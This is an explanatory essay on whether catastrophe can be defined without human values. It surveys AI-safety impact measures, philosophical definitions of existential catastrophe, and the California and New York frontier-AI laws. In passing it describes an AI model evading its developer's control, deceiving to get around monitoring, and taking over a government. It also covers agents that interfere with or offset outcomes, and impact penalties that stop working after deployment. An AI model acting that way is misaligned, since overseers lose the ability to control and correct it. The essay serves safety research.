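# Defining catastrophe without reference to human values

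## What would it mean to define catastrophe without human values?

People usually define a catastrophe by what they lose, such as lives, cities, or the prospects of later generations. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, want a definition that does not depend on any such list. Designers who haven't managed to write down everything people care about could then still try to rule out the worst things their machine could do. A *value-neutral* definition of catastrophe does not depend on the content of one particular set of values. Nobody has produced one that everyone accepts, and researchers even use "neutral" in different senses.

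One difficulty is that an agent could object to almost anything. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, imagined an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. For that agent, the first tied shoe permanently destroyed everything of value.

Any event can be the worst possible outcome under some *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by some standard. One such function gives 0 to every history of the universe that contains the event and 1 to every history that does not. Turner described a similar function to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), which assigns 1 to the exact history the universe turns out to have and 0 to all others. Humanity has always maximised that function perfectly, which is why Turner did not think much of such functions as a way to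 describe agents. They are still mathematically valid, so "bad by some possible standard" excludes nothing, and a definition of catastrophe needs a stricter condition.

### A robot, a vase and a cup of tea

A small example will help define the terms. A robot holding a cup of tea stands at one end of a room. A table is at the other end, and a vase on a stand blocks the straight path to it.

An *outcome* is what results from the robot's behaviour. For most purposes this room has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the tea reaches the table and whether the vase survives. For the shoelace agent, we need a finer definition of an outcome as the whole history of events, because the final state of a room may not show who tied what. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, such as "forward, forward, put down the cup". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, so it also covers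 what to do if a cat walks in.

A *reward function* applies the idea of utility to the states an agent passes through, summed over time. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the standard form of the sum, which they call the return:

r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive states, r is the reward for being in each, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9. The straight path takes two steps and breaks the vase on the first. The path around the vase takes four steps. The robot can also stay where it is. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step at which the tea is on the table. Another, which represents the designer's preferences, gives the same reward plus 1 for every step at which the vase is whole.

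| Plan | Return, tea only | Return, tea and vase |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 9 | 9 |
| Around the vase | 7.29 | 17.29 |
| Stay put | 0 | 10 |

A robot that optimises the tea-only function goes straight through and breaks the vase. That function is a *proxy objective*, an imperfect stand-in for what the designer prefers, and by the designer's standard the robot would have done better to stay put (10 against 9). Marklund and colleagues make the same point with a robot and a vase. They call performance detrimental if it falls below the value of deploying no agent, but they describe a knocked-over vase as "hardly catastrophic". Distance from the best plan is not much of a guide to catastrophe either. Staying put falls 7.29 short of the best of the three plans, which is nearly as far as the 8.29 for breaking the vase, even though staying put leaves the room as it was. A catastrophe has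 to be much worse than doing nothing, and the dispute is over where the threshold for catastrophe comes from.

### Three meanings of "value-neutral"

A definition can avoid depending on one set of values in at least three ways, and they are easy to run together.

One way to define catastrophe without human values is to use a *value-free* definition, which mentions no values at all. A crude example is "An event is a catastrophe if it displaces more than a cubic kilometre of rock." Anyone with the right instruments can apply this definition, whatever they care about, although somebody still had to decide to measure rock.

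A *value-robust* definition still refers to values, but to a great many at once. It counts an event as a catastrophe if the event is catastrophic under almost all utility functions. The shoelace agent doesn't undermine this definition, because its unusual utility function is only one of very many.

The last kind of definition is a *template*, which leaves a blank for the values and uses the same formula whatever fills it. Marklund and colleagues write the designer's reward function as an unknown, r*, and define catastrophe using quantities calculated from it. They state that a catastrophic course of events is catastrophic from the designer's perspective. Their earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), has the same structure. It sets a safety threshold no higher than the value of the world when the agent arrives, and treats performance below that threshold as catastrophic.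 A definition in *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic* has two blanks. One value function is catastrophic to a given degree for another if pursuing the first with ever more optimising power eventually pushes the expected value of the second below a chosen number and keeps it there. This has to hold for every optimiser and every set of starting beliefs. People would normally put a machine's goal in the first blank and human values in the second, but the formula also allows the reverse.

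An asteroid strike meets the value-free definition above because it moves a lot of rock. It also comes close to meeting a value-robust one, since people, trout and a machine that builds red cubes could all do little afterwards. Turner calls an event that destroys most agents' ability to get what they want an *objective catastrophe*. The strike falls short of a fully value-robust definition because, as Andrew Jacob Sauer pointed out in a comment on Turner's post, an asteroid is excellent at preventing torture and at achieving nearly every other goal that consists in something not happening. A template filled with ordinary human preferences would class the strike as a catastrophe, but one filled only with the wish that torture should stop would class it as a success. The word "almost" in "almost all utility functions" allows for such exceptions.

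Whether a broken vase counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. A value-free definition based on displaced rock would exclude it. One based on irreversible change might well include it, because the shards won't reassemble, but would then also have to include every boiled egg. Under a value-robust definition the vase barely matters, because nearly every goal is about as achievable without it. The result under the template depends on what fills it in. In the tea example, the designer is only slightly worse off than if the robot had stayed put. With one number changed, so that an intact vase is worth 1,000 a step, the same accident takes the designer from 10,000 to 9.

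The three definitions differ most clearly on a lost game of Go. Turner's post also imagines that all possible value disappears if humanity loses to an AI at Go even once. Physically, a defeat is a few stones on a board, and it leaves most goals unaffected, so neither a value-free nor a value-robust definition would count it as a catastrophe. A template with that preference in the blank would class it as total ruin. Turner finds the preference silly and argues that human goals don't work this way. If they did, learning that some single thing had once happened would partly ruin the universe for good, which he thinks is unrealistic. Martín Soto replied in the comments that it sounds quite realistic, given how people regard extreme suffering and events like the Holocaust. His disagreement with Turner is limited, because he grants that the future can still get better, which the shoelace agent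 could never grant. He argues only that one past horror may be so bad that later good struggles to outweigh it. Even that is a problem for anyone who hopes to define catastrophe without human values, because an event could be dreadful for people while leaving most possible goals untouched.

Value-robust definitions also face the problem of how to count goals. For every utility function that assigns 0 to histories containing an event and 1 to the rest, there is another that swaps the numbers, making the event the best possible outcome. If all functions of this kind count equally, every event, including the asteroid, is good for as many of them as it is bad for. To avoid this result, a definition has to leave some goals out, give some more weight than others, or measure how much of each goal remains achievable after the event (its *attainable utility*) rather than whether the event serves the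 goal.

"Value-neutral" also has a different meaning in the same literature. Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, applies it to optimisation procedures, which find good actions for whatever goal they are given. A procedure is neutral over a set of objectives if it does not tend to help any of them more than the others. He proposes to measure this by the standard deviation of the objectives' gains compared with doing nothing. A procedure that served easily specified goals well and everything else badly would score poorly. An event that set every goal back by an equal amount would be a disaster, but its standard deviation would be zero, so neutrality between goals does not imply the absence of catastrophe.

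### Why anyone wants one

The motive for leaving out human values is mostly practical, since designers usually manage to write down only part of what they want. Turner's examples on AXRP are instructions like "cross the room" or "make me widgets", which contain nothing about breaking things or getting in other agents' way. Filling in the rest is hard even under generous assumptions. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer with enough time could, in principle, write their preferences out as a computer program. But before starting, the designer does not know which of the many possible programs is the right one. Marklund and colleagues call this *specification uncertainty* and represent it as a probability distribution over reward functions. Designers may also lack more than time, which would make the problem harder.

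But suppose the designer could specify catastrophe separately. The designer could then tell the robot to "bring the tea, and do nothing catastrophic", without listing vases, cats, carpets and everything else in the house. The robot might still break the vase, but it would not do anything on the scale of the asteroid. In another episode of the podcast, AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who studies the side effects of AI systems, said that many of the feared outcomes are side effects, as when a machine told to make paperclips converts the Earth into them. She said that human values are complicated, and that a general rule of thumb such as "have a low impact" may be easier to capture. She described the work as pursuing "minimalistic value alignment".

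A prohibition based on the machine's best guess about human values fails wherever that guess is wrong. If the machine has wrongly learned that people don't mind losing the atmosphere, a rule against doing what people would mind won't protect the atmosphere. A prohibition independent of the guess could still hold when the guess is bad, which is the main appeal of value-free and value-robust prohibitions.

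Hubinger doubts that this approach really saves work. He considers adding an impact penalty, a term that penalises large effects, to the training objective. For the objective to then match what the designers want, he argues, the penalty would have to capture basically everything they might care about, and it is unclear what they would have gained by using one. This seems right as an argument against a complete solution, but it is weaker against the more modest aim of ruling out the worst outcomes. The disagreement there depends on whether catastrophes have something simple in common. If nearly all of them involve, say, people losing the ability to shape what happens next, a short definition could cover them without mentioning music, friendship or justice. But a list of catastrophes would be about as long as a list of human values if each one is a catastrophe because of the particular thing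 it destroys.

A template gives an answer only once the values are filled in, so a designer who can't specify them can't use it to decide which of the robot's plans to forbid. It is still useful for theoretical work. Marklund and colleagues want results about when a misaligned agent produces catastrophe rather than mere disappointment, and they can reason about r* without writing it out.

We need to find out what the definition should be and how many of an agent's possible plans it would rule out. These questions constrain each other. The shoelace standard rules out every plan in which anybody gets dressed for a run, so a machine that obeyed it would be useless, while a threshold set at the destruction of the galaxy would permit nearly everything people fear. We also need to decide whether to count plans or outcomes. If the tea robot can stay still or move in one of four directions at each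 step, it has 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, ten-step plans, all of which end in one of four combinations of tea and vase. The vase is broken in two of those four outcomes, but the share of plans that break it may be very different.

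## Where do values enter the definitions used in philosophy and law?

Philosophers who study risk and legislators who regulate AI have mostly not tried to keep values out of their definitions of catastrophe. Their definitions still show which parts depend on values and which don't.

The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* begins by comparing two death tolls from Austria. A train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. In 2010, 552 people died on Austria's roads, but few would call that a catastrophe, since road deaths had been falling for years. A definition based only on the number of deaths would wrongly rank the road deaths as the greater catastrophe.

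### A threshold on a scale of utility

Stefánsson reports a definition by Martin Peterson, another philosopher. It starts with an agent i, who may be one person or a whole society, and that agent's utility function uᵢ. For every such function there is some number n, and an outcome o is catastrophic for the agent exactly when

uᵢ(o) ≤ n

This definition is a template, so what counts as a catastrophe depends on the agent. A toddler's death is typically a catastrophe for its parents but not for the country, and the definition allows for both. If n is 0, all of recent history counts as a catastrophe for the shoelace agent.

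Values enter this definition in two places. The utility function ranks the outcomes, and n marks the point in the ranking where catastrophe begins. The ranking does not determine n, so two governments could agree on how bad every possible accident would be and still disagree about which accidents are catastrophes. Some economists similarly define a catastrophe as an event that pushes consumption, rather than utility, below a certain level or reduces it by a certain amount. Consumption is easier to measure, but somebody still has to decide that it is the thing to protect.

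Peterson also considers definitions that measure how far an outcome falls below the best available. The comparison can be with the highest utility possible in the situation, or with the highest *expected utility* of any option, which is the average of the option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent can have 10 for certain, or a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 99% chance of 5. The highest possible utility is 1,000, and the highest expected utility is the ticket's 14.95. Taking the certain 10 falls 990 short of the first and 4.95 short of the second. If a shortfall of 500 is a catastrophe, then declining the ticket is a catastrophe by the first measure, which is the same problem that arose when the tea robot stayed put.

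Stefánsson's main objection to the simple threshold is that the result depends on what counts as one outcome. If a government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die over four months, we might treat those deaths as a single outcome of the decision, and the total could fall below n. If no single decision caused the deaths, it is more natural to see many separate outcomes, none of which is a catastrophe. A society that treats catastrophic risks differently from other risks would then respond differently to the same number of deaths, depending on how it grouped them.

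He also points out that the threshold has no effect on an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the threshold n is −500, and the agent must choose between a certain 9 and a gamble with a 1% chance of −1,000 and a 99% chance of 20. The gamble has an expected utility of 9.8, so the agent accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe to gain 0.8 in expected utility. Peterson proved that aversion to catastrophe, in this sense, violates principles even weaker than the requirements of expected utility theory. A designer who wants a machine to avoid catastrophes therefore has to add a rule about them, and the machine will then sometimes reject the option with the highest expected utility.

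The cut-off is also sharp, so an outcome with a utility of exactly n would stop being catastrophic if it improved at all. The jurist Richard Posner's definition, which Stefánsson quotes, instead requires a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. This definition fits Kaprun better than the road deaths. But because it requires suddenness, a slow disaster might not qualify however much it destroyed.

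R. L. Keeney's definition looks more neutral because it uses only arithmetic. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, it classes the one with more potential deaths as more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson argues that this is plausible only if "fatalities" covers much more than deaths, possibly the total loss of welfare, because some losses destabilise a society far more than others. Anyone who applies this broader version needs a theory of welfare and precise probabilities, and nobody has such probabilities for the risks from AI.

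### Extinction and the value of the future

Some philosophers use the term *existential catastrophe* for an event that ruins the future of humanity. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys definitions of the term, beginning with the extinction of the human species. A biologist could apply that definition without any view about what is good. But under it, humans evolving into a different species whose members live well would wrongly count as a catastrophe. The definition also makes an existential catastrophe inevitable, since the universe will eventually be unable to support life. Greaves revises it to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

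She still classes the revised definition as purely descriptive, meaning that it uses no evaluative concepts. But people need a theory of the good to write it, even if they don't need one to apply it. She included intelligence and sentience because she thinks they make humanity's survival especially valuable, and she doesn't require the survivors to live on Earth because location has no moral importance in itself.

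The revised definition is also too narrow for Greaves's purposes. Humanity would survive a nuclear war that left a small population living at subsistence level forever, or a totalitarian government that permanently took over the world and made most future lives miserable. She therefore considers definitions based on how much value an event destroys, using extinction as a benchmark. The value of humanity's future is the difference in value between what will happen and what would happen if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of that value.

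Greaves's counterexample is a person who helps somebody cross the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants sets up a permanent dictatorship. The help caused the loss, so under the definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds that a little strange, though not clearly wrong. The problem goes away if the definition uses *expected* value, because nobody could have predicted the dictatorship.

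With expected value, an event is an existential catastrophe if

(expected value before − expected value given the event) > α × (expected value before − expected value given immediate extinction)

Here α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable, so the evaluator still has to choose the threshold.

Another of her cases, *Secret lock-in*, concerns the phrase "given the event". A dictatorship rules the world and people hope to overthrow it, but its technology has secretly made it permanent. Suppose they give a 10% chance that it is permanent, and that the future is worth 60 if they can recover, 5 if they can't, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. The expected value of the future is 54.5. If they find out that the dictatorship is permanent, it drops to 5, a loss of about 91%. The discovery would then count as an existential catastrophe,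 although it only revealed one that had already happened. Greaves avoids this by asking what the event would cause, using a method called counterfactual imaging. Since learning about the dictatorship doesn't make it permanent, the expected value used to judge the discovery stays at 54.5.

That repair concerns causes and probabilities, so people with different values could all accept it. But the numbers 60 and 5 come from a theory of what makes a future good, as does the assumption that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves adopts this assumption for simplicity and acknowledges that it is controversial. Suppose an evaluator thinks humanity's future will contain more suffering than happiness, and assigns it a value of −100 and extinction a value of 0. With α at 90%, the right-hand side of the formula is −90. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, which is greater than −90, so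 it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that people who don't think extinction is very bad would need a different benchmark.

### Can "potential" be neutral?

The best-known definitions refer to potential instead of value. Greaves quotes Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Nick Bostrom's definition includes premature extinction and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" openly refers to values. Ord's definition has no such word, so it might seem that people could agree about what humanity can do without agreeing about what it should do.

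If potential simply meant the range of futures that humanity could bring about, a treaty that made nuclear war permanently impossible would reduce it, but nobody would call that treaty a catastrophe. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, follows Ord's definition and adds that a collapse of civilisation qualifies only if it is global and irreversible. The eradication of smallpox was also global and may be irreversible, but it differs from a catastrophe because the futures it ruled out were bad.

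Greaves considers three ways to make "potential" more precise. One is the value of the best future that is still possible. She objects that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, and gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has hardly changed, but the expected value of the future has fallen sharply. Suppose humanity's future was worth 100 before the takeover, and is now worth 5 if the dictatorship survives and 100 if it is overthrown. Its expected value is now 5.95, a loss of about 94%.

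Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity does the best it can. Greaves rejects this reading because many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes because people won't do the best they can. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to the expected value of the future without that assumption. On all three readings, someone has to judge how good the possible futures are. Potential could instead mean the ability to achieve many different goals, but that definition requires a general account of power and a way to choose the goals.

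Greaves's preferred definition takes the one based on expected value and adds that the loss must be permanent. Without this condition, the definition would include a case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century and life then returns to normal. She suggests leaving this case out because it is unrealistic and because the disasters people worry about would reduce welfare across the whole future. Permanence is a descriptive condition, but these reasons for including it depend on beliefs about which disasters are likely and which matter most. More generally, Greaves notes that whoever writes descriptive wording relies on their own values and factual beliefs, so someone with different ones may think it picks out the wrong cases.

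### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have taken the descriptive approach much further. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

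The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the things on a list:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

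The words "single incident" settle Stefánsson's question about grouping, at least in theory. An accident that killed as many people as Kaprun would exceed the statute's number, but 552 deaths in separate accidents would not.

New York adopted the same figures after first using a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally used the term "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the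 amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

The New York State Senate's amended text, *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition almost word for word, including the thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. An incident that seriously injured 60 people would have fallen below the original threshold but exceeds the new one. The legislature made this change to bring its law into line with California's, not in response to any new finding about how bad 60 injuries are.

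In one imaginary case, a frontier model evades its developer's control and takes over a country's government. Nobody is hurt and nobody loses any property, but the citizens can never again choose or remove their rulers. Evading control is on the statutory list, but neither law would call this harm catastrophic, because the model has caused no deaths, injuries or property damage. Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is defined by the same thresholds.

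A plan to take over a country would probably carry a serious risk of violence, and that risk could meet the definition even if the takeover turned out peaceful. The omission still matters because a more skilful, less violent takeover is less likely to meet the definition. Both laws also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government.

Greaves's definition could count the bloodless takeover as a catastrophe, depending on the evaluator's values. Suppose the new rulers keep everyone healthy, rich and entertained, and two evaluators agree on every fact about the takeover. One who cares only about welfare might lower their estimate of the future's value from 100 to 95 and see no catastrophe. The other, who thinks self-government is most of what makes a human future worth having, might lower it to 5 and conclude that the takeover is a catastrophe.

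In the other case, a model acting without human oversight steals $1.2 billion from an investment fund owned by a dozen extremely rich people, who all remain rich afterwards. This exceeds the threshold in both states, since theft is on the list and "property" includes intangible property. But both laws exclude losses in the value of equity, so a cyberattack that wiped $100 billion off the value of companies' shares and did no other damage would not count, even if millions of people depended on those shares for their pensions. The original New York bill had no such exclusion. By most people's standards the fall in share prices is worse, and a utility function that gave any weight to how many people lose out would probably rank it that way.

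### What fixed thresholds gain

One advantage of the statutory thresholds is that a legislator who fears human extinction and one who mainly wants to protect businesses can both vote for them. New York could copy California's without first settling what makes a future good. The thresholds are also much easier to check than a loss of expected value, because after an incident investigators can count the dead and injured and estimate the damage, whatever their own views about the good life. However, the laws define a *risk*, so developers also have to make uncertain but mostly factual judgements beforehand about which harms are foreseeable and whether their model would materially contribute to them.

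The omissions may be tolerable given what the laws do. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes both laws as focused on transparency and reporting rather than on restricting the release of models. If a threshold is too narrow, some developers will leave a danger out of their paperwork. The same threshold would be much more dangerous if it were the only prohibition on a capable machine, because the machine could permanently end a country's self-government without breaking the rule.

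Values still determine which harms a definition counts. Both laws count deaths, serious injuries and harm to property, but leave out political freedom and wild animals that nobody owns. Values also determine how much harm is catastrophic, and a fixed threshold can stop matching the judgement behind it. With inflation at 3% a year, a billion dollars would lose half its purchasing power in about 23 years, so smaller real losses would qualify as catastrophic. California's law requires annual recommendations on whether to update its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not its definition of "catastrophic risk".

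## Can catastrophe be defined as a large or irreversible change in the world?

A statute that defines catastrophe by deaths and dollars reflects its drafters' judgment about which losses matter. To define catastrophe without such a judgment, one could try comparing the world after an agent acts with the world as it would otherwise have been, and calling a large enough difference a catastrophe.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out a proposal of this kind, though they wanted to restrain a machine, not to define catastrophe. They give the AI the utility function

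U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, such as making paperclips, R is a penalty for the size of its effect on the world, and μ sets the penalty's weight. They put an upper limit on u and none on R, so the AI can't make up for an enormous effect by producing enough paperclips. To turn this into a definition of catastrophe, we would choose a value of R above which an effect is catastrophic.

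The penalty also needs a second world for comparison, and Armstrong and Levinstein use one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then estimate what would probably happen if the signal were blocked, and R measures how far that differs from what will probably happen now that the AI is running.

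### Twenty billion questions

Every action changes the positions of particles everywhere it can have an effect, so comparing complete physical states would reveal a difference whatever the AI did. Armstrong and Levinstein note that it hardly matters if the US president's atoms end up slightly to the left of where they would have been. They therefore describe the world with a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They treat two worlds as the same if they agree on every variable. They think millions or billions of variables might be necessary, and call the approach "twenty billion questions".

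If V is one possible combination of values for all the variables, one version of the penalty is

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off)|

The variables an AI is penalized for changing, such as Io's rotation, don't have to matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them, so the penalty works more like a tripwire than a measure of harm. They accept that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before then.

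The formula can give a catastrophe a very low score when there are many variables. Suppose ten yes-or-no variables record unpredictable weather, so that their 1,024 combinations are equally likely, and an eleventh records whether anyone is alive. If the AI kills everybody and the weather stays unpredictable, each combination with living people falls in probability from 1/1,024 to 0, and each combination without them rises from 0 to 1/1,024. R is about 0.001, and more weather variables would make it smaller. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula could also work. One such version would add up all the differences and halve the total, which gives the highest possible score of 1 in this case. But if the variables also include whether a lamp is on, and the lamp would certainly have been off without the AI, an AI that only switches it on also scores 1.

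Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities rather than actual outcomes because, in a chaotic world, small actions can have large, unpredictable effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly as a result, decides a very close election. The effect is large, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so they don't want it to count. *Low impact*, an entry on AI safety, challenges this solution. It raises the question of whether an AI could then release poisons into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, that depends on which variables are listed. The formula would detect the poison's effect if the list included the total number of deaths, but might miss it if the list only covered named individuals.

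### One room, three descriptions

The choice of variables can also reverse the ranking of two events. Suppose someone is asleep in a room with a shelf of forty books. A fan might stir the air for a minute, a robot might shuffle the books, or the sleeper might die.

One way to measure a change is to multiply each kilogram of matter by how many metres it ends up from where it would have been, then add the results. The air in a fairly large room weighs about 60 kilograms, so a fan that moves it two metres on average scores 120. Moving forty half-kilogram books one metre each scores 20. When the sleeper's heart stops, about five kilograms of blood stay in place instead of moving up to a metre away, so the death scores about 5. Another description of the world records only the numbers of living people and whole vases, while a more detailed one also records the position of each book.

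| Event | Matter moved (kg × m) | People and vases | People, vases and books |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan stirs the air | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| A robot shuffles the books | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| The sleeper dies | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All three descriptions are accurate. Under the first, the fan is a larger change than the death, and under the second it is smaller. The second gets this right only because somebody chose to count people. Even counting people isn't enough, because once books are counted too, shuffling a shelf is forty times as large a change as a death.

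In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will significantly shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to specify which changes are relevant to people.

*Low impact* describes a further danger if the AI's description of the world changes as it learns. During training, the AI might believe that most of its actions leave most things untouched, and the penalty would steer it towards small effects. It might later learn that every action affects every particle it can influence. If the penalty counts affected particles, every action then gets the same maximum penalty, and the penalty no longer affects the AI's choices. An AI that was safe in testing would therefore be unsafe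 after deployment.

Even with a perfect description of the world, the size of a change doesn't show whether it is for better or worse. The distance from a healthy Earth to a ruined one is the same as the distance back. If diverting an asteroid towards the Earth is a catastrophe because it makes a large difference, then diverting away one that would have hit must be a catastrophe too. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a low-impact AI would not aim a laser at an incoming asteroid. They propose using two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate for the laser and considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser would miss, so neither AI predicts that it will have much impact, and together they save the planet. This might get useful work out of such AIs, but the definition would still classify the rescue as a catastrophe.

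### Changes that nobody can undo

Hitting the Earth with an asteroid and saving it from one differ in reversibility, which seems to need no reference to values. People could still ruin the planet after a rescue, but nobody could restore it after the impact. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Reversibility*, a post on the EA Forum, gives the example of a glass at the edge of a table. It is easier to stand the glass up after knocking it onto its side than to glue it together after knocking it to the floor.

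Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this idea into a formula. They define the *reachability* of one state from another as

R(x; y) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the quickest route, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. (If chance affects the route, they take an average.) Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in state y and 0 if it can never get there. If γ is exactly 1 and chance plays no part, every state the agent can eventually reach scores 1, however long the journey.

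The simplest measure of irreversibility is then 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the actual state and s′ is the *baseline*, the state used for comparison. This gives the maximum score of 1 to any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to break one vase to do its job would have no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which averages the loss over every state:

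d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over every state x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states. For each state x, the formula measures how much harder x is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline. It counts only losses of reachability.

Krakovna and colleagues analyze a four-state world that contains only two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. In the table, γ is 1, the baseline is the state with both vases whole, and each entry shows whether the agent can still reach the state at the top of the column.

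| Actual state | Both whole | Only A broken | Only B broken | Both broken | Relative reachability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |

After the agent breaks vase A, it can never reach the state in which both are whole or the state in which only B is broken. It has lost two states out of four, so the loss is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it loses three states. With γ at 0.9, the loss for breaking A is slightly smaller, at 0.475, because the agent would have needed a step to break B even from the baseline.

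Relative reachability also distinguishes the asteroid impact from the rescue. The impact makes nearly every familiar state of the Earth unreachable, whereas the rescue mainly rules out states that would follow from that particular impact. This improves on distance, and the formula still doesn't refer to anyone's values.

### What should the baseline be?

The choice of baseline is easy in the two-vase world because nothing happens there unless the agent acts, but most environments also change on their own. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines, and each creates a different problem.

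The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent arrived. In the Sushi environment of Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person at the end, who will eat it. Eating it is irreversible, so the starting state becomes unreachable. An agent that tries to keep the starting state reachable therefore takes the sushi off the belt, which the researchers call *interference*. A definition of catastrophe that used this baseline would also attribute to the agent every irreversible loss after its arrival, including losses from earthquakes.

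The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to stop them. But in the Vase environment, the agent's task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. After collecting its reward for the rescue, the agent can bring the world closer to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. In a worse example from *Low impact*, an AI cures cancer and then takes other actions to keep the annual number of deaths where it would have been without the cure.

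The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the next comparison starts with the vase safe, so putting it back would count as new damage. The comparison must also include later effects, because a vase that the agent has just put on a moving belt is not yet broken. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its last action.

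The inaction baseline fails where doing nothing would be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so compared with inaction, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. It could also do much worse damage without penalty. Naiff and Goel add that offsetting, where an agent undoes its own effects, is sometimes desirable. For example, if a robot opens the front door on its way to buy groceries, people want it to close the door again.

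Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on small grids with a simple learning agent. The agent's score was its reward for the task minus β times the penalty, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Besides Sushi and Vase, they used a Box environment, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. These are the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99:

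| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi | safe | safe |
| Inaction | safe | puts the vase back | safe |
| Stepwise inaction | safe | safe | safe |

The simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), failed in the Box environment with every baseline because moving the box in either direction was irreversible and earned the maximum penalty. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The method compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered impractical for anything more complex than a small grid. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. For each penalty, they chose the strength, β, that produced the best behaviour according to a separate score for what the designer wanted, which was hidden from the agent. The strength of the penalty therefore depended on the designer's values, even though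 its definition did not refer to them.

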